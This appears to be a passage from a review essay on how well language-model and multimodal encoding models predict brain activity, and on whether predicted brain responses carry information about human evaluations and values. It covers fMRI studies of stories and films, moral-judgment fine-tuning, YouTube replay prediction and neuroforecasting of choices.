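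Longer recordings have similar problems, though researchers can correct for them. Antonello and colleagues noticed that a language model's features encode how recently a story began, and that the signal in some voxels drifts during the first minute or so of a scan. Together, these effects inflated scores by up to 20% in some places, so they excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from scoring.

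Surprisal is harder to dismiss as a mere confound. It measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. People find surprising words harder to process, so the brain and the language model are both sensitive to predictability. But surprisal is a single number that doesn't capture what the sentence means. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found that surprisal alone predicted responses in frontal language regions fairly well. In one of these regions, the middle frontal gyrus, adding the language model's features did not significantly improve the predictions. They also list Tuckute's experiment among the evidence that processing difficulty drives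 the strength of the response. That experiment is the most impressive demonstration of control over the brain, but its results may be due in good part to how hard or easy the sentences were to process.

The last rival explanation is that a language model's features are rich enough to predict almost anything about a story. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that the features most useful for predicting the brain also carried information about how loud the speech was, even though the language models had received only a transcript. Presumably certain words and sentence positions go with louder speech, and the regression used this correlation.

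### Taking the prediction apart

A total score can't separate these explanations, so several groups have tried to find out which of a language model's features do the work. Lepori and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features that are mostly switched off. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used the same tool. If *x* is the list of activations for a word, the autoencoder looks for feature strengths *f_k* and directions *d_k* that minimize

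‖x − b − Σ f_k d_k‖² + λ Σ |f_k|

where *b* is a constant offset. The second term penalizes using many features at once. In Guo and colleagues' version for GPT-2 XL, about 50 of 16,384 features are active at a time. People can often name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, which is rarely possible with the original activations.

Paris and Finn instead limited how much information could pass from the language model to the brain. An ordinary regression can use a different combination of features for every voxel. In reduced-rank regression, all voxels have to share *k* combinations:

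ŷᵥ = cᵥ · (Az)

*z* is the full list of features, *A* compresses it to *k* numbers, and *cᵥ* holds voxel *v*'s weights on those numbers. Raising *k* until the score stops improving shows how many combinations of features are needed for the prediction.

The third approach starts from properties that people can understand. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) rated each content word in its context on 65 properties, such as color, motion, harm and pleasantness, and compared these ratings with the features of LLaMA2-7B.

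| Study | Recordings | What replaced the full features | Prediction that survived | Features that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | 8 people, 200 sentences, 7-tesla fMRI | About 18 sparse features per voxel, plus surprisal | Nearly all | Scenery, people, emotions, sentence difficulty |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 people, 27 stories, fMRI | Sparse features labeled as meaning | 94% of the peak correlation | Objects, events, emotions, social life, places |
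| Paris and Finn | A podcast and a film (electrodes), stories (fMRI) | 1% to 3% of the dimensions | All | Sentence position, uncertainty about the next word |
| Kolling and Toneva | 7 people, 10 stories, fMRI | 65 rated properties | 71% of the variance | Concrete properties more than abstract ones |

The prediction needs only a small part of the language model. For the podcast, Paris and Finn needed an average of about 20 combinations of the 1,600 numbers GPT-2 XL has for each word. The combinations also worked for people whose recordings weren't used to find them, and to some extent for other datasets, so they are not specific to one brain.

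That is good evidence of a shared signal, but not of shared thought, because the same compression worked for a randomly initialized GPT-2, which understands nothing. Paris and Finn also can't tell whether the brain uses only a few of the model's dimensions or the recordings are too coarse to show more. Coarseness probably matters, because the features that best predicted brain activity depended on the recording method. They were similar in the two sets of electrode recordings (a correlation of 0.70), but neither set resembled the fMRI results (about −0.1). Concreteness, for instance, stood out only in fMRI. Lepori and colleagues had just 200 sentences, which also limits how many features they could justify using in a regression.

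The two studies seem to disagree about which of the language model's features relate to brain responses. Lepori and colleagues found that brain responses relate mostly to the model's most general features, the first 128 out of about 32,000. Paris and Finn found that the directions in which the model's activations vary most are a poor guide to brain responses, since it took hundreds of them to match a few dozen directions chosen for prediction. Both findings can be right if the brain-related features are a small subset of the general ones.

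Features about meaning clearly play a part. Guo and colleagues predicted in advance where five kinds of meaning would matter, such as emotion in the anterior temporal lobe and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and the observed pattern agreed fairly well (rank correlation 0.72). But one of their three sources for the predictions was Huth and colleagues' map, which also came from people listening to Moth stories, so the test was not fully independent. The 94% figure should also be read with caution because it is a share of a correlation, equivalent to about 88% of the variance, and "meaning" covered some 6,700 features. GPT-4 assigned the labels, and human annotators changed 11% of the "meaning" labels they checked.

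Kolling and Toneva's result is easier to interpret. LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9% of the variance in the recordings, the 65 properties explained 2.8%, and the two together still explained 3.9%. The shared part is therefore

3.9 + 2.8 − 3.9 = 2.8 points

which is 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explained. Most of its success could come from knowing roughly what each word is about. Some of it could be even simpler, since the ratings add up over the words in each scan and so also rise with the number of content words.

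The remaining 29% might reflect the thread of the story, since LLaMA2-7B had at least 256 words of context and the ratings used only ten. That would support the idea that the model follows a story as a person does. But the remainder might also reflect grammar, position or something else that the properties leave out. Giving the model and the ratings the same context would help to distinguish these explanations.

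### Films, the default mode network and prefrontal cortex

The areas most often associated with thinking are outside the classic language regions. The default mode network, which is active during daydreaming, includes the precuneus, the angular gyrus and parts of prefrontal cortex. Huth and colleagues found that several areas in this network respond to social words. They suggested that these areas might represent the same topics during conscious thought, which would make it possible to decode what someone is thinking about.

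Encoding models can predict activity in the default mode network when people listen to stories. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*, Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026) grouped voxels whose activity rises and falls together and predicted each group's activity from a language model. The average correlation was about 0.59 in the auditory network, 0.52 in the language network and 0.18 in the visual network, which listening engages little. The researchers also describe the default mode network and the frontoparietal network, which supports control and working memory, as well predicted. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions were close to the noise ceiling for the precuneus but well below it for the angular gyrus and parts of prefrontal cortex.

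The ceiling includes only responses that repeat, so a model can score near it in the precuneus without capturing the listener's thoughts. Antonello and colleagues averaged the responses to ten playings of one story. If only 10% of a voxel's variance repeated from one playing to the next, a perfect model would correlate at 0.73 with the ten-playing average but explain just 10% of the variance in any single playing. The other 90% would be scanner noise mixed with the private reflection associated with the default mode network, which includes the precuneus.

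Prediction accuracy drops more between sensory areas and these regions for films, but the Algonauts score doesn't show this because it is averaged over the entire cortex. One leading entry's best parcel scored about three times that average. TRIBE did best in auditory and language areas, while the second-placed team's predictions were weakest around the temporal pole, in limbic areas and in parts of a network for social behavior and emotion.

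Language over a long stretch of time seems to predict activity in the default mode network. TRIBE v2, which uses a long stretch of transcript, beat the speech model RABBiT on spoken stories in two of the network's main regions, the precuneus and posterior cingulate. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a hint. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes a more detailed method, which extracts sparse features from AI models that process pictures, sound and text together, then picks the 50 most selective features for each of seven brain networks. It will pick 50 for the default mode network even if none is very selective for it, so the size of the difference between networks matters more than which features are picked.

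### How much of cognition the models reach

The safest claim is that models and brains both represent word meaning. The evidence holds after controlling for word rate and speech sounds, and researchers find the same broad subjects whether they start from word counts, sparse features or ratings. The claim that both represent the content of scenes is nearly as safe, because models predict visual areas well and a feature for places and scenery appears often in Lepori and colleagues' results.

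The evidence is less certain for social content. Lepori and colleagues found a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people, relationships and emotions. In five of their eight participants, 80% of these voxels lay in the left temporo-parietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, even though the search did not use location. The other three participants had few such voxels or none. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined where GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses poorly and found two main themes: physical common sense, and social and emotional intelligence. Fine-tuning the model on those subjects improved its predictions. Current language models are far better at both than GPT-2 XL, so part of this gap may already have closed.

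Encoding studies have hardly tested reasoning, planning or choice. The review *Linguistics and human brain* notes that most experiments have people passively read or listen, and that few involve conversation or working out what a speaker intends. Listeners may well reason about a story, but the data don't record when they do or what they conclude. High scores in prefrontal cortex don't show that a model captures this reasoning, since surprisal alone can produce some of them.

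A fairer test would give people a puzzle that only some of them solve. Everyone would read the same words, so word rate, surprisal and subject matter would be the same. A language model that has solved the puzzle should have features that represent the answer. If those features predicted brain activity only in the people who solved the puzzle, that would be evidence that the model and the solvers had arrived at the same thought.

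## Whether predicted responses carry information about values

Even a model that followed a story as a person does would not necessarily reflect what the person thinks of the characters' behavior. Discussions of brain data and human values tend to run three abilities together:

- recognizing emotional or moral content, such as noticing that a character has broken a promise
- predicting a person's evaluation of it, such as whether a viewer will hold the broken promise against the character
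- having values that affect what one does, as when someone keeps a promise at a cost to themselves

An encoding model's predictions could be useful to AI safety if they contained information about how people evaluate things. The model makes no choices, so it has no values of its own, but a good con artist can also recognize people's feelings and predict their judgments without sharing their values. Donoso's proposal to train AI on activity in the brain's valuation regions depends on the predictions containing this information whenever the activity is estimated by software rather than measured.

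### Recognizing emotion in films

AI models recognize much of a film's emotional content without any brain data. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rate how pleasant or unpleasant each moment of three animated films was. One model's smoothed ratings of a ten-minute excerpt from *Despicable Me* correlated at 0.74 with the average human rating.

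They then tested whether such ratings help to predict brain activity, using recordings from 66 people aged 5 to 22 who had watched the *Despicable Me* excerpt and a short film called *The Present*, 13 minutes in all. The encoding model had 128 visual features, 64 features from AI-written descriptions of the scenes, and six social features. Four of the social features were human and machine ratings of a scene's pleasantness and of how strongly it conveyed the characters' thoughts and feelings. The other two were the number of people on screen and whether a face was visible.

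The visual features predicted activity best, across nearly all of the cortex. The social features did not significantly predict activity in any of the 114 brain regions. The films' emotional content may still have affected the viewers' brains. The visual features and the descriptions also carried information about faces and people, so the regression may have attributed some of the social features' contribution to them. In addition, the people who rated pleasantness were 17 to 28 years old, and their ratings may not match how a five-year-old would react to the same scenes.

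The comparison between films is more worrying for inferring evaluations from brain activity. Human ratings of pleasantness correlated mostly negatively with brain activity during *The Present* and *Despicable Me*, but almost entirely positively during *Partly Cloudy*. Only one of 114 regions tracked pleasantness in the same direction in all three films, compared with 12 for the characters' thoughts and feelings. Different people watched *Partly Cloudy*, in a different scanning setup, which may account for some of the inconsistency. Even so, a system that learned to infer pleasantness from brain activity during one film could easily get the sign wrong in another.

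The gains from brain-tuning for social understanding also do not always carry over to new material. Policzer and colleagues tuned an audio-video model separately on each of six people's brain responses to *Friends*, and it became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips. The gain remained when they excluded clips from *Friends*, and training the model on the same episodes without the brain data did not produce it. But tuning did not make the model better at identifying emotions in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera.

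All of this concerns recognition. So does TRIBE v2's success with stories about emotional and physical pain.

### Fine-tuning on moral judgments

The most direct attempt to improve a language model's moral judgment with brain data found no benefit. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used fMRI recordings from an older experiment in which volunteers read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4.

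Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four BERT-type language models, with 108 million to 864 million parameters, on everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, on the recordings, or on both. For the recordings, the models were trained to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of the scenario. The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on new ETHICS questions and its brain similarity. They defined brain similarity as the encoding score of a regression that predicts held-out brain activity from the model's activations.

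| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI | Brain similarity, no fine-tuning | Brain similarity, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The accuracies are averages over training runs, and they are too erratic to rule out a small effect in either direction. Guessing gets about half the questions right, so an average of 53% means many runs learned almost nothing. DeBERTa's average for ETHICS alone comes from just three runs, the best of which reached 92%.

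The brain-similarity scores are more informative. Training on the recordings did not help the models predict other recordings from the same experiment. The largest model's score went from 0.271 to 0.273, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The models apparently never learned a general link between the scenarios and the brain activity, so the experiment could not show whether such a link would improve moral judgment. Regions associated with moral reasoning and with understanding other minds also did no better than visual regions, which Karpov and colleagues had included as a control and expected to show no improvement.

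The four models may have failed to learn from the recordings because they were old or because the dataset was small. Their age probably isn't the reason. Policzer and colleagues tuned a model with about 90 million parameters, fewer than any of these four, and tuning improved its predictions of its target region. But they had about 28 hours of scans from each person, and Moussa and Toneva also succeeded with a lot of data per person. Karpov and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs more recordings of moral reasoning.

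Using a current language model might even make a benefit harder to find, because the model would already be far better at everyday moral judgments, leaving less for the scans to add.

### Which moments people replay

Behavior that leaves a public record makes it easier to test whether a model can predict people's evaluations. YouTube shows which parts of a video viewers replay most. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey compared this replay data with TRIBE's predictions for the first minute of 48 videos.

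The paper describes its model as the winner of the 2025 Algonauts contest, which was the first TRIBE. But the results apply to TRIBE v2, because the paper names the released TRIBE v2 weights and the predictions cover 20,484 points on the cortex, not the 1,000 parcels that the first TRIBE predicted.

For each second, Sahu and Pandey reduced the prediction to one number, the overall size of the response:

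e(t) = √[ (1/V) Σ P_v(t)² ]

Here *P_v(t)* is the predicted activity at point *v*, and *V* is the number of points. Both this curve and the replay curve tend to change during a video, whatever its content, because people often replay openings. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a quadratic in time to each curve, subtracted it, and correlated the residuals.

The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Soundtrack loudness did about as well, at 0.040. Even a correlation of 0.15 would explain only about 2% of the variation in replays. Noise in the replay data can't account for the low correlation, since the replay curves are reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach about 0.9.

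A more flexible method predicted replays no better than a baseline that ignored the brain predictions. Sahu and Pandey compressed the predicted brain activity to 100 numbers per second, trained a regression on 47 videos to predict replays from those numbers, and tested it on the remaining video. Repeating this for every video gave an average correlation of 0.47. The baseline, which used the average replay curve of the training videos as its prediction, also gave 0.47.

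Replay curves share a shape that subtracting a quadratic cannot remove. For example, if viewers of most videos skip back to the moment just after the introduction, the curves would have a narrow peak there that remains after the subtraction. A regression can learn when the peak usually occurs and predict it for a new video without using anything specific to that video. When Sahu and Pandey removed the shared shape with a more flexible curve, the correlation dropped to 0.14, and the predictions fitted other videos' replay curves just as well (0.15).

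The overall size of the response might also be the wrong measure, because it treats rises and falls in activity alike. Activity in a valuation region could rise for something people like and fall for something they dislike. Sahu and Pandey therefore also tested the signed average of predicted activity in three cortical regions involved in value or salience. The correlations were 0.088 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 0.037 in the anterior insula and 0.015 in the anterior cingulate, none significantly different from zero.

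The analysis could not test the ventral striatum, the region with the best record of forecasting what people choose, because it used only predictions for the cortical surface. The TRIBE v2 paper also describes predictions for the accumbens, which is part of this region, so the approach itself does not rule out such a test.

Another approach uses agreement between viewers, because earlier research found that audiences tend to prefer videos during which different viewers' brain activity rises and falls together. The released TRIBE v2 predicts only an average viewer's responses, so Sahu and Pandey trained simpler models on the four *Friends* viewers and measured how well the four predictions agreed at each moment. Agreement did not correlate with replays either (r = −0.04). One likely reason is that encoding models don't have the lapses of attention that make real viewers' responses diverge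 when they get bored.

### Measured activity can forecast choices

Recordings of actual brain activity have done better. For *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's own choices, but only accumbens activity also forecast how the projects did online weeks later.

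Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested this further with new online samples of 2,956 people for crowdfunding and 992 for choosing videos to watch. The table shows how much of the variation in the online choices they could explain with data from two laboratory groups of about 40 people each.

| Information from the laboratory group | Crowdfunding | Videos |
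|---|---|---|
| Their choices | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Their brain activity (accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex) | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| Both | 31.1% | 22.7% |

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only a few dozen projects and videos. They are still the best evidence so far that brain signals can add information that choices do not, which must be true for training AI on brain signals to be worthwhile.

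Genevsky and colleagues explain the result by splitting the value *U* of option *o* to person *i* into two parts:

U(i, o) = V_shared(o) + V_personal(i, o)

They propose that the accumbens mostly reflects a quick emotional reaction that people share, and that the medial prefrontal cortex combines this reaction with memories and circumstances, which differ from person to person. In their data, accumbens responses to the same options were significantly correlated across people, but medial prefrontal responses were not.

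*Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, a larger analysis, supports the same conclusion. It pooled 16 fMRI datasets on persuasive messages in marketing, politics and health. According to Penn Today's *brain activity reveals what makes persuasive messages stick*, activity in emotion-related regions was associated with a message's success among large audiences but did not predict its effect on the people scanned.

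This complicates teaching AI human values, because the signal that generalizes best appears to be the first emotional reaction, and the more personal, considered part of an evaluation generalizes worst. A system trained to maximize accumbens activity might become very good at producing videos that people click on, but not necessarily ones they are glad to have watched.

Measured brain signals can also guide an AI system. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) trained a classifier to estimate from scalp recordings whether someone was satisfied with an AI-generated image, then used the estimates to steer further image generation. The aim was to help people who cannot easily speak or type. The system needs a recording from the user, so its success does not show that a predicted response would work as well.

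### How a prediction can lose the signal

Sahu and Pandey suggest that their test failed because a model trained on a group keeps the typical response and discards individual variation. This explanation fits poorly with the crowdfunding results. Averaging over many people cancels most of V_personal and keeps V_shared, so averaging should help if V_shared forecasts a market.

Another difference is that the crowdfunding research forecast which projects people would choose, while the YouTube study mainly tested which moments within a video they would replay. Sahu and Pandey also tested whether videos with stronger predicted responses had more views, and found a correlation of −0.09. But nearly all of their videos were very popular, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

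A predicted response also depends only on the stimulus. Any information it contains about replays must therefore already be in the video, and another AI model could in principle learn it directly from the video. Predicted responses could still be useful, because the average response of a large group also depends mainly on the stimulus. A perfect model of the average accumbens response would forecast funding as accurately as scans of a large group would, but TRIBE v2 is far from perfect in this part of the brain.

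The model's scores below the cortex are a half to a third of its scores in the cortex, so it explains only a quarter to a ninth as much of the variance there. D'Ascoli and colleagues also found that the scores were fairly uniform across the subcortical regions. This may be because the model mostly predicts something these regions share, such as general arousal, rather than what each one does. Poor signal deep in the brain must account for some of the shortfall, but measured accumbens activity was still useful for forecasting when averaged over only 20 to 25 people.

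A weak prediction loses much of a signal's value. Suppose that measured accumbens activity correlates at 0.5 with online choices, and that a model's prediction correlates at 0.2 with the measured activity. If the model's errors are unrelated to the choices, and it captures the value-related part of the activity no better or worse than the rest, the prediction should correlate with the choices at about

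0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

With 48 videos, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss it.

The model could also miss the value-related part entirely with little effect on its encoding score. Suppose sights and sounds account for 20% of the variance in a region's activity, value for a separate 5%, and noise for the rest. A model that predicted both perfectly would score √0.25 = 0.50, while one that predicted only the response to sights and sounds would score √0.20 ≈ 0.45. Training on squared error therefore puts little pressure on the model to learn the value-related 5%, especially if value is harder to compute from a film than motion or loudness.

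Predicted activity can still contain useful information about behavior. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, used TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity to predict the memorability of short videos (how likely people are to recognize them later). Rodrigues compared these predictions with ones made from the features of V-JEPA 2, the video model that TRIBE v2 uses. If the predicted brain activity did better, TRIBE v2's training on brain data must have made some information about the videos easier to use.

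| Collection | Clips | Predicted brain activity | V-JEPA 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.415 | 0.368 |

The scores are rank correlations with human memory. Predicted brain activity scored higher than the alternative on one collection and lower on the other, Memento10k, a reversal too large to put down to chance. It scored lower on Memento10k even though some of TRIBE v2's training clips came from that collection. Rodrigues had planned to test whether predicted activity would score higher there, and reports that it did not.

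Memorability depends heavily on visual areas, where TRIBE v2's predictions are fairly good. On Memento10k, the information that V-JEPA 2 missed was concentrated in those areas. This is a partial counterexample to the YouTube result, but it is weak evidence about value, because an event such as a car crash can be memorable even though few people would choose it.

### Recordings of people making choices

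TRIBE v2 was trained on brain recordings of people watching and listening, with almost nothing at stake. Supporters of brain data can fairly reply that nobody has trained such a model on many recordings of people making choices that matter to them, so the failures so far don't show that predicted responses can't carry information about values.

Some evidence suggests that this difference affects the recordings. In *Just watching the game ain't enough*, 11 men played a tank game in a scanner and also watched a recording of someone else's game. Each win or loss had the same monetary value for them in both conditions. The striatum responded more strongly when they played. The orbitomedial prefrontal cortex, however, responded more to wins than to losses in both conditions, so passive viewing weakens the brain's reward signals without removing all of them.

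The pooled persuasion studies come closest to the missing dataset. They record how 572 participants, far more than the 25 in TRIBE v2's training data, responded to 739 messages. Their 21,688 trials are enough to find regions whose average activity correlates with persuasion, but there are only about 38 trials per person, which is very little for learning how one person evaluates things. Many of the messages also concern topics, such as advertising, on which people have no strong moral views.

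The crowdfunding recordings come closer to real choices, but they cover a few dozen projects and about as many people. In the moral-judgment recordings, volunteers rated strangers in made-up scenarios, and their answers had no consequences for anyone.

Collecting a large dataset of this kind would be slow, because a difficult choice takes time and people can't repeat one as if for the first time. As a quicker first test, researchers could run TRIBE v2 on the videos that Genevsky and colleagues used and compare its predictions for the accumbens with the activity measured in the scanner. If the measured activity forecast the online choices and the predicted activity did not, the model or its training data would be at fault, because the people, videos and choices would be the same.
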